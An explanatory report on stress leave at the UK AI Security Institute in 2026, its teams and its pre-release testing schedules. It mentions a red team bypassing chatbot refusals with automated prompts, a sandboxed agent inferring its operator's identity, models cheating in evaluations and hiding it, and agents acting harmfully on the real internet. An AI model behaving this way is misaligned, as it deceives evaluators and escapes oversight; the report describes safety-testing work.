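# Stress leave among staff at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026

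## What the AI Security Institute is and what its staff do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government research organisation that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all worked with it, in some cases by giving it models they had not yet released. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several AISI employees were signed off work with stress and were receiving counselling.

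### Origins, name and place in government

The Institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023. The Taskforce started with £100 million and recruited AI researchers into the civil service. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year, and recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of progress had surprised even them. He turned the Taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

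The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the new body, explained why it was needed in a founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper said that most testing of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, to no common standard, and that outsiders could not check the results. Some tests also needed secret knowledge, about weapons for instance, that only a government holds. The Institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

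DSIT also stated plainly that the Institute would not regulate, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. Its staff could tell a company and ministers what they had found about a model, and the company would then decide whether to release it. This was still the case in May 2026, although the government had announced plans in 2024 to give the Institute a basis in law.

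On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, changed the name to the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributed the change to a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. This slightly overstates the continuity, since in 2023 DSIT had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the subjects of the Institute's early tests. But the Institute had worked on security from the start, and most of that work continued.

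In the summer of 2026, the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and shared its functions among other departments. The Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The government website now lists the Cabinet Office as the Institute's parent department, though the Institute's own website still listed DSIT in November. The reports of stress appeared about two months after the move.

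### Frontier models, evaluations and testing before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. DSIT acknowledged in 2023 that people dispute the term, and used it loosely for the cutting edge of the technology. The models that qualify change over time. The Institute published its tests of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and by September 2026 its staff were writing about GPT-6 Astra, according to the list of posts in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. A test that was hard enough for o1 may be too easy to reveal anything about GPT-6 Astra, so the staff have to keep building new ones.

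An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Under DSIT's definition, it is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for release. *Our First Year*, by Oliver Ilott, the Institute's first director, and Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, described three main methods in November 2024. In automated benchmarks, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick reading of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work directly with the model through realistic scenarios. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which resembles a clinical trial. Novices or students attempt steps of a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure how much it helps them.

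By February 2024, the Institute had begun pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating models before their public release. Its first published tests of this kind, on o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were done jointly with its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Access to unreleased models depends on agreement with the companies. The staff also test models that are already public, including Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

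The Institute does not publish all of its results. Ilott and Leung explained that many contain sensitive material, and the Institute shares some of its work only with particular government agencies and companies. This makes it hard to judge from its publications how much work it does. The Institute had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary, and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) put the total at more than 30 by December 2025. In these totals, a quick check of a public model counts the same as a long study of an unreleased one.

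### The teams

The Institute's technical staff work in teams that mostly follow the type of risk.

The cyber team measures how far a model can get in a computer attack by itself. Some of its tests are "capture the flag" exercises, short puzzles in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Others use a cyber range, a mock network in which the model must complete many steps in sequence. One simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

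A separate team, Chem-Bio, works on chemical and biological risks, mainly whether AI could help someone make a weapon they could not otherwise make. In October 2026 it published a study of whether AI coding agents can rebuild specialised biological software from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original software gives less protection than its makers hope.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse. The institute's red team attacks these safeguards. It is led by Xander Davies, a computer scientist who was 25 when The New York Times visited in May 2026. The reporter watched four of the staff try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused at first, but after they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step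 recipe. The team had recently broken the protections on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The team sends its results to the model's developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers and users intend when nobody is attacking it. They place models in simulated situations and watch for unwanted behaviour, such as a model quietly sabotaging AI safety research it was asked to assist with. The Institute also funds outside alignment research. Its Alignment Project, a fund with several partners, announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, when its total funding reached £27 million. Staff working on "control" assume that a model may misbehave anyway and look for ways to catch it. One group attacks the monitoring systems that AI companies use on their own models, to see what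 those systems miss.

The human influence team studies how talking with AI affects people. Its best-known experiment, published in *Science* in December 2025, examined what makes chatbots persuasive and had more than 76,000 participants. The team has also tested whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks, and how the wording of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter and agree with the user.

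Engineers build the tools that other staff depend on. Their main product is Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which other governments and some AI developers have adopted. They also maintain sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments where staff can let an AI agent act without affecting anything outside. Sealing them is difficult. In an exercise the Institute described in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox worked out the organisation's name, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the research, despite the engineers' first countermeasures.

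These divisions overlap in practice. The red team publishes on alignment as well as safeguards, and an evaluation of a single model can draw on several teams. A criminal misuse team, set up with the Home Office in 2025, works on fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Policy, operations and strategy staff brief ministers and officials, deal with the companies and run the organisation.

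### Leadership, headcount and budget

Adam Beaumont, previously head of AI at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, took over from Ilott as interim director in 2025, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, became director. De Zoete had been in the job for only a few weeks when the newspaper story appeared. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) also named Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. Leung was chief technology officer until the end of September. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, has been chair since the Institute began.

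The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. It also mentions policy, operations and strategy teams, but gives no number for them and no overall total. Secondary reports put the whole staff at about 250, of whom 100 are technical. The technical figure fits the Institute's own, while the total is plausible but unconfirmed. The closest support for the total is the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announced the hiring of an Institute strategist in 2026 and described the Institute's growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over two years. The New York Times wrote of roughly 100 employees, which looks like a count of the technical staff alone.

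The difference matters for the reports of stress because nobody has a firm figure for the total number of staff. The same handful of absences would be two and a half times as large a share of 100 people as of 250. The official figures do show fast growth. The Institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and that number has more than tripled in about two and a half years, so many of the staff must be fairly new.

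The Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The UK government has separately allocated it £240 million in the research budgets for 2026/27 to 2029/30, an average of £60 million a year. The figures may differ because they include different things. Either annual figure is far more than the roughly $10 million CAISI was due to receive in 2026. The New York Times reported £360 million in government backing but gave no period, so that number can't be used as an annual budget. The Institute also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. Its salaries are high for the civil service but low for the AI industry.

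### What "signed off work" means

The Institute's employees work on civil service terms, and the ordinary British rules on sick leave apply to them. An employee who is ill for seven days or fewer, including weekends, needs no medical evidence. They tell the employer and usually fill in a short form when they return, which is known as self-certification.

When an employee has been off sick for more than a week, the employer can ask for a fit note, formally a Statement of Fitness for Work. A doctor, nurse, occupational therapist, pharmacist or physiotherapist can certify either that the patient is not fit for work, or that they may be fit for work if the employer makes some change, such as shorter hours, lighter duties or a gradual return. In everyday speech, "signed off" means certified as not fit for work, so it implies an absence of more than a week that a health professional thought justified.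 Somebody who stays at home exhausted for four days and then returns has not normally been signed off.

A fit note is a poor guide to the cause of an illness. It gives the condition, often in a word or two, and "stress" or "anxiety" is a common entry. The person who signs it has usually heard only the patient's account, has not seen the workplace and has no duty to find out what caused the illness. A bereavement, a divorce, debts or months of impossible deadlines can all lead to the same entry, and frequently more than one of them contributes. A note that gives "work-related stress" is some evidence about the job, but it is based on what the patient told a clinician, without any investigation of the employer.

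Managers may learn more by talking to the employee, who can choose how much to tell them. This health information is confidential, which limits what the Institute could publish about individual cases in such a small organisation. Counselling is a weaker sign than a fit note because it requires no certificate and many people have it while working full time.

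## What was reported in September 2026 and how well it is supported

The claims about stress at the Institute come from one Financial Times article. This report describes the article second-hand, using a public post by one of the reporters, a comment by someone who had read the article, and other outlets' summaries. Where these differ, the reporter's wording is more reliable, because the summaries shorten the article and some also translate it.

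Secondary sources date the article to 21 or 22 September 2026. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026), a summary for the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, gives 22 September. The dates probably differ because newspapers often put a story online the evening before they print it.

AI risk was already getting unusually heavy news coverage. About two weeks earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME cover story published on 15 September, described growing alarm inside the industry. This coverage may help explain why reporters were asking about the mood of people who work on AI. It doesn't show that the publicity made anyone ill, because anyone who had been off for more than a week by 22 September had stopped work by the middle of the month, and may have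 stopped long before Coxon resigned.

### The claims about the Institute's staff

The central claim, which the reporter's post attributes to four people with knowledge of the matter, is that multiple employees were signed off work with stress and were receiving counselling. The absences are the easiest part of the story to get right. Colleagues notice when somebody stops coming to work, and managers have to find cover, but it is harder for them to know the reason for an absence.

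In the Korean version, according to 이, several employees took leave because of mental difficulties *or* had professional counselling, where the reporter's post has "and". With "or", "several" could cover one or two people on leave and a few more who saw a counsellor but kept working, which would be much less serious. The Korean text also uses a general term for a leave of absence, which omits that a health professional had certified the person as unfit for work. The reporter's version deserves more weight on both points, though even "and" does not settle whether everyone on leave was also having counselling.

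Counselling is more private than absence, so outsiders are less likely to know about it. It would help to know who arranged it. If the Institute brought in counsellors for a whole team, its managers had presumably recognised a shared problem, but we could infer little about the workplace if a few people found their own.

The article also reported low morale and burnout. Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness caused by prolonged stress at work, and is not in itself a medical diagnosis. Low morale and burnout are judgements about a group, and colleagues can honestly disagree about them. Four people may describe a workplace as burnt out while others there say they are tired but like the job. A staff survey with a good response rate would be better evidence than any number of interviews. It is also somewhat unclear whom "burnout" describes, because the article applies the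 word to researchers who study AI's dangers in general, in a passage that covers both the people who develop AI and the people who check its safety.

The sources gave two causes, the tight schedule for testing models before their release and alarm at AI's growing capabilities and rapid rollout. In 이's summary, the technology was spreading faster than expected while its performance rose steeply, so the alarm included some surprise, which the institute was founded to minimise.

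Both causes fit what was happening at the time. *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), covered OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 15 September and concerns that the model was harder to monitor for misbehaviour than its predecessors. The Institute's staff were writing about the same model that month. The major release shortly before the article and the concern outside the Institute make the sources' explanation believable, but they can't show that a deadline or a test result made a particular person ill.

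The two causes would also be difficult to separate, because a new model brings a deadline and the work done to meet it may produce the frightening result. But they need different remedies. More staff or more time would ease the schedule pressure, but would do little for somebody who believes that the models are becoming dangerous faster than anyone can respond. More time with the models might even make that person feel worse.

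According to accounts of the article, researchers working on cyber and biological risks were particularly alarmed, but nobody has said publicly that the employees on leave came from those teams. The researchers' alarm does not establish that they took leave, because people can keep working while badly frightened, and staff who never see the test results can be signed off after months of late nights.

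### What four anonymous sources can establish

Journalists commonly use "with knowledge of the matter" to describe a source they believe was in a position to know. That could be a manager, a teammate, an official elsewhere in government or someone on leave. A reader of the article says its sources included former staff. If so, they could describe the pace of testing from memory, but may have heard about the latest absences from friends who stayed. Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones, but they are also more likely to have been unhappy there.

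The sources had good reasons to stay anonymous. Civil servants generally need permission to talk to journalists about their work, and the story concerns other people's health in an organisation small enough for colleagues to guess who is meant. The anonymity is therefore not evidence that the story is weak, but readers do have to trust the newspaper's judgement of its sources.

Four sources is a respectable number for a story of this kind. One person can misremember, exaggerate or hold a grudge, but four people are unlikely to all be wrong about whether several colleagues were off work. If all four heard the news from the same colleague, though, the newspaper effectively had only one source. Readers can't check this, but the reporters could, because they know who the four are.

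Anonymous interviews are much weaker evidence of how widespread a problem is. Few people contact a newspaper to say that their team is fine, so worried or angry staff would be overrepresented even if every source was truthful and careful. Interviews are also weak evidence of causes, unless the person speaking is the one who was ill. A colleague who already thinks the testing schedule is unreasonable will naturally blame it for somebody's absence, and may know nothing about that person's life outside work.

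The Korean story by 이 attributes its claims about the Institute to the Financial Times and names no source of its own, so it adds no independent support to the original report. The only other direct evidence about the absences is the Institute's reply to the Financial Times.

On this evidence, more than one employee was very likely off work with what colleagues understood to be stress. Some current or recent people at the Institute likely blamed the testing schedule and their fears about AI. Whether they were right about the cause is uncertain, and the reporting gives almost no basis for judging how the staff as a whole were doing.

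### What is not public

Several basic facts have not been made public:

- How many people were signed off. "Multiple" could mean three or a dozen, which is anywhere from about 1% to 12% of the staff, depending on the headcount used. Only against ordinary absence rates could any figure in that range be called unusual.
- Which teams they worked in, and whether they did testing at all.
- How long they were away, whether their absences overlapped, and whether any of them had returned by the time the article appeared. Three people off in the same month would disrupt the work much more than three spread over a year.
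- What the diagnosis was in each case.
- Whether the two causes were the employees' own explanation or their colleagues' interpretation.

The last gap matters most. If the people on leave said that the schedule and the test results had made them ill, that would be first-hand testimony, though not proof. If the explanation came from colleagues, it is mainly evidence of what staff were worried about.

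Some of these facts should probably stay private, but the Institute could publish an overall sickness absence rate without exposing anybody.

### Strain and resignations at the AI companies

The same article described strain and resignations at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Summaries can easily confuse staff at these companies with staff at the Institute. The headline of 이's piece includes the question "are we making a monster?" and refers to AI developers going on sick leave and resigning one after another, but the opening paragraphs describe leave at the Institute, which does not develop models.

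The evidence about the companies is better, because several of the people concerned have spoken under their own names. The article's example was Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked at OpenAI from 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and left after four months. *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology* (Higgins, 2026) dates the resignation to 8 September, while Hiscott and Hendrycks give 9 September. Both dates are right, because the ID of Coxon's post on X encodes a time about four minutes after midnight UTC on 9 September, when it was still the afternoon of the 8th in California.

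Coxon was a capabilities researcher, whose job was to make models stronger and more autonomous. At first the work felt much like other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese summary of interviews that New York Magazine published on 5 October, reports that this changed as he looked at what the next round of models was likely to be able to do. He realised that he might be afraid of the model his colleagues were about to train, or of the one after it. He particularly feared that AI research would begin to run without human direction. Researchers still have to supply ideas and point the models towards useful questions.

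A few days after resigning, Coxon appeared on Laura Kuenssberg's Sunday programme on the BBC. He said that failing to slow AI development soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term, as The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reported. He also said that people still at Anthropic were frightened. Coxon can speak first-hand about his own reasons. His account of his former colleagues' feelings is much like the account of the Institute's staff given by the newspaper's four sources, except that the public knows who he is and can take that into account.

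Three days before the Financial Times article, *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026) listed Coxon with nine other scientists who had resigned and warned about AI. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of the three companies, who had left in different years and for different reasons. Some feared losing control of the technology. Others objected to military work, or thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. People therefore do not always resign from AI companies because they fear extinction, and a count of departures would overstate how many left for Coxon's reasons.

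### Why company staff are a different case

Coxon, like other company researchers, was helping to build the systems he feared. His work was meant to bring the next model closer, so his alarm raised the question of whether he should be doing it at all. Testers at the Institute don't have that direct responsibility, because measuring how well a model can break into a network doesn't make it better at hacking, and the result may help its developer add protections. Testers are more likely to struggle with helplessness, since the Institute can report a danger but the company still decides whether to release the model.

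Resigning has different effects at an AI company and at the Institute. When Coxon left Anthropic, he stopped contributing to something he thought was dangerous, and his departure drew attention to the danger. One person in 不懂经's account described the reasoning as not wanting to take part, resigning, probably telling everyone, and then having no idea what to do. When a frightened tester resigns from the Institute, there is one fewer person to check the next model. This may partly explain why the reports about the Institute concerned sick leave while those about the companies mainly concerned resignations, although differences in sick pay and employment terms could explain as much.

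The two groups also have different reasons to keep quiet. According to 不懂经, companies may let departing staff keep shares they have already earned only if they sign an agreement not to disparage their former employer. The Institute's staff have no such shares, but they must follow civil service rules on speaking to the press and keep some of their results secret. A company researcher who is willing to give up the shares can resign and go on television the same week, but a serving civil servant has fewer ways to raise a concern in public, which is one reason the evidence from the Institute is anonymous.

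Their complaints about management differ too. Former company employees told New York Magazine that leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing. These employees had known about the risks when they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they lost trust in the people running the companies. At the Institute, the decisions that worry staff most are made by people in other organisations, not by their own managers.

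The groups are not fully separate, however, because people move between them. The New York Times described the Institute as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google. The Institute says that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Some of the testers will have friends at the companies and have followed the September resignations closely. Many probably took the job because they were already worried about AI, as some of the company researchers did. Alarm among them is therefore weaker evidence of a change at work than it would be among people who arrived without strong views.

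## How an unreleased model is tested and where the time pressure comes from

The newspaper's sources said the tight schedule for testing models before release was one cause of the stress. The developer sets the release date, and the Institute has to fit its work into the time before it. The procedure outlined below comes from AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). Its timings are out of date, but the Institute's later publications describe most of the same steps.

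### The steps of a test

A test starts with an agreement about which version of the model the Institute will get, what its staff may do with it and for how long. Policy and strategy staff deal with the company, presumably with technical staff telling them what the tests require. In 2024 the Institute wanted a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests, alongside the version meant for the public. It also wanted to be able to switch safeguards off and to talk regularly with the company's own testers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) notes that "sufficient access" still has no agreed meaning. The study left out government regulators, but the Institute negotiates with the same companies.

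Slow negotiations leave less time for testing if the release date doesn't move, and limited access restricts what testers can learn. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the Institute had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis because it lacked full access to their written reasoning.

Specialists should have most of the tests ready before the model arrives. In 2024 the Institute designed, reviewed and approved its experiments in advance, along with a draft report of the kinds of claims it expected to make, so that research directors and outside advisers could object while there was still time to make changes. Preparing early moves a lot of work out of the access window if the existing tests are hard enough for the new model. The cyber team has been building progressively harder tests since 2023, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of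 Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A team still finishing its report on one model will find it easy to postpone preparing for the next.

When the developer opens access, engineers connect the model to Inspect, the Institute's testing software, and check that it works. Only staff on a named list may take part. In 2024 the Institute used separate code names for the company and the exercise. This secrecy presumably makes it harder to borrow a colleague for two days when a team falls behind. The developer may also deliver the model late. If it replaces the model with a newer version partway through, the testers have to decide which tests to repeat.

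The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Researchers try different prompts and settings, give the model tools, train it further on similar tasks or look for ways around its refusals. They do this on practice tasks kept separate from the real test, because a setup tuned on the test questions would make the model look more capable than it is. Elicitation has no natural end, so a team can always cut it short, but doing so usually makes the model seem weaker than it is. AISI admitted in 2024 that it was far from sure it had found the limit of any model's abilities.

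The automated tests then run, often hundreds of times for one model. Engineers have to keep the test environments working and deal with runs that crash, while subject specialists probe the model by hand. If time is short, the team can set fewer tasks, repeat each one less often or stop each run sooner. Human uplift studies are hard to fit in before a release because they are so slow.

Every run produces a transcript that records the task, the model's messages and the tools it used. Staff read transcripts to find out why a run ended as it did, because a bug in the test may have caused a failure, or an unintended shortcut may have led to a success. The software produces a score even if nobody reads the transcripts, so a team that is running late can skip much of the reading and still report a result.

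Staff also have to check the scoring. AI graders mark many of the open-ended answers using criteria written by experts, and the Institute calibrates the graders against marks from human experts. Senior researchers review the results, and anything odd may mean rerunning a test. If they notice the problem late, the team may no longer have time to rerun it.

The Institute then reports to the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards or change its plans, and briefs government. A public report may come later. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) dates the Institute's published results to 13 April. Staff may therefore still be writing about one model after its release while they prepare for the next.

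### Why the release date sets the deadline

A warning is most useful before the company releases the model. Findings that arrive a week after release may lead to better safeguards, but they can't affect the decision to release, and people may already have misused the model.

The developer has its own reasons to keep the test short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer test takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model can also change so much during a long test that the results are for a different model from the one released. Testers therefore get more time if they start on an unfinished model, but very little if they wait for the final version.

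In 2024 the Institute was considering doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model as a compromise. It had not worked out how to decide whether two models were similar enough.

Delays inside the company can shorten the testing window further. If the final version is ready four days late and the launch date doesn't move, the testers lose those four days. The company gives access voluntarily, so the Institute can ask for more time but cannot require it.

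### How much time testers have had

The testing windows in the table below are all for Anthropic's models, and other developers may have given testers more or less time. Most of the figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in which the newsletter writer miclchen collected them from system cards, the technical reports that companies publish alongside their models.

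| Model | Release | Time for testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | One week for external evaluators | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Less than a week for the Institute, from 22 September | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Eight days for the Institute, from 13 November; one week for CAISI | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Three working days for the Institute | miclchen |

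The Institute received Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday, and Anthropic launched it the following Monday. The testers had less than seven days, presumably because their findings were due before the launch. Anthropic described this as "fairly short notice". The eight days for Opus 4.5 began on a Thursday and included a weekend, so staff had about six working days unless they worked through it.

Only the timing of GPT-6 Astra's test is public. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said in September 2026 that the Institute had tested the model the previous week, before its release. The spokesperson did not say how long the test lasted.

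These windows are short by published standards. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. The Institute had three for Opus 4.6. Its own 2024 plan allowed one to two weeks for fully automated tests, the lightest kind, including checks and reporting. It allowed the same for tests with some manual work, and several weeks for the most intensive tests. The Institute had presumably become faster by February 2026, but it probably also left some work undone before the release.

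Evaluators have complained about time pressure for years. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote in one report that it had done most of the work in one week. Charnock and colleagues argued that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, and usually have no time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. In its July 2026 post on cheating, AISI warned that pressure to work quickly could make it hard to do the verification needed for high-confidence results.

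All these complaints are about the quality of the results, not the hours people worked. A team with only three days can respond by doing less. A short window strains staff when they feel unable to do less, perhaps because they think the model is dangerous.

### Why each test has become more work

Models can now complete much longer tasks, so the tests have had to become longer too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by December 2025.

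Tasks that take people longer also need more computing, which evaluators usually measure in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens that AI agents needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task needed thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needed millions, and a week-long task needed billions. The fit is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. It covers only cyber and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot around it.

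A limit on tokens therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first. No model could finish the Institute's 20-hour simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. The Institute had earlier set a limit of 2.5 million when measuring progress on its shorter cyber tasks. It has since used limits of 50 million, and sometimes more than 100 million.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) gives one reason for the increase. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Success also rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain takes twice as many tokens as the one before.

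Time is a bigger difficulty with these tasks than the computing bill. The average run cost about $10 at the 50-million-token limit, so 400 runs would cost roughly $4,000, although some newer tests use hundreds of millions of tokens. Extra computers let a team start more runs at once, but they can't do much to speed up a single long run in which each step depends on the last. If a fault appears near the end of a run, the team may have lost a day.

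The transcripts have grown along with the runs. An October 2025 post by an Institute team, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, covered 6,390 transcripts. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* puts a typical transcript at dozens of pages. Even at 24 pages each, the 6,390 transcripts would total more than 150,000 pages.

Individual runs can now be far larger. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a single run in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to write a machine-learning paper. The run produced about 13 million tokens, and the model delegated work to other AI agents 79 times. Those agents produced 89% of the text, so a reviewer who read only the main agent's record would have missed most of what happened. The researchers, most of them at the Institute, wrote that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts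 and the pace of releases.

Cheating makes it riskier to leave transcripts unread. AISI counts a model as cheating when it breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope to reach the goal, whether or not it means to deceive. A model might search the internet for the answer, or attack the testing software instead of the practice target. The Institute found cheating attempts by every model it checked and in all its cyber capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

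An undetected cheat can make a harmless model look dangerous, so someone has to check the successes. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The Institute built an AI monitor to search the transcripts, but it can miss cases, and staff still review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation the Institute publishes. CAISI also used AI reviewers to help look for cheating, because it found that relying on people to read every transcript was infeasible.

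The Institute added more checks after an incident that July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation of seven models, with 122 runs, in which some agents took harmful action on the real internet. Staff stopped the evaluation and reviewed all the runs over the following hours and days. They found that mistakes in the setup had led agents in some runs to believe the task had no legitimate solution. The Institute decided to monitor such tests as they run, check that each task is solvable, and look through past evaluations for similar behaviour. These precautions are sensible, but they take time from people who also have new models to test.

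### A worked schedule

Nobody outside the Institute knows how many people work on a typical test or how they divide their time. The figures below are made up for illustration, though a few hundred runs per model is realistic given the 475 runs for GPT-5.4.

Suppose six people each work five eight-hour days, or 240 hours between them. Setup and elicitation take 80 hours, and checking the results and writing the report take 40. Starting each run and dealing with faults takes someone six minutes. The remaining time is available for reading transcripts.

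| | 400 runs | 800 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff time | 240 hours | 240 hours |
| Setup and elicitation | 80 hours | 80 hours |
| Starting runs and dealing with faults | 40 hours | 80 hours |
| Checking results and writing the report | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Left for reading transcripts | 80 hours | 40 hours |
| Reading time per run | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |

Doubling the number of runs cuts the reading time for each transcript by three quarters, because the extra runs take up staff time and the remaining hours have to cover twice as many transcripts. At three minutes per transcript, staff cannot read one that is dozens of pages long.

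To keep spending 12 minutes on each run, the team would need another 120 hours, which could come from three more people for the week, two and a half more days, or an extra four hours a day from each of the six. If the release date is fixed and nobody else is on the access list, the team has to either work 12-hour days or leave transcripts unread.

The team could read only the transcripts that an AI monitor flags. If the monitor flagged 14% of the 800 runs, staff would have about 21 minutes for each flagged transcript, but they would not see anything the monitor missed. With a three-day window, as for Opus 4.6, the team would have only 144 hours. Even with 400 runs, the team would be 16 hours short, not counting time to read transcripts.

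### Tools that save effort

The Institute has built software to reduce both the number of runs and the time needed to understand them. Evaluators normally decide in advance how often to repeat every task. *optstop*, a program the Institute introduced in *Optimal stopping*, instead keeps estimating the model's performance as results come in, and stops when the estimate is precise enough or has settled. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, used a test of 200 questions with ten repeats each, so the program saved between 1,140 and 1,940 of 2,000 runs.

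Even the smallest of those savings would cut the 800 runs in the worked schedule to 344, giving the team about 15 minutes to read each transcript. But the savings will probably be smaller on the Institute's hardest tests, because evaluators already plan fewer repeats of long, expensive runs. The program also needs more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since one rare success may be what the testers are looking for.

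Transect, the subject of the paper by Pilditch and colleagues, arranges a long run on a timeline, uses AI models to label what the agent was doing at each point, and links each label to the original text. A reviewer can go straight to a strange episode without reading hundreds of pages. Transect builds on an earlier program called Inspect Scout. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains how to use that earlier program. Several AI models may agree on a label and all be wrong, so the reviewer still has to check anything important.

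Building and maintaining these tools also takes work, often by the same kind of engineer that the tests need. The Institute published optstop no later than 28 September 2026 and Transect in early October. Staff may have had working versions earlier, but there is no public evidence that either tool had eased the schedule by the time the reports of stress appeared.

### The models tested in 2026

The AI Security Institute's list of posts gives a partial sequence of the year's tests. The table adds known release dates from sources including OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The May date comes from Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

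| Model | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February (release) | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April (announcement) | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 23 April (release) | About 16 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | 13 May (Institute's results) | About 20 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June (release) | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By 21 July (Institute's results) | Up to 42 |
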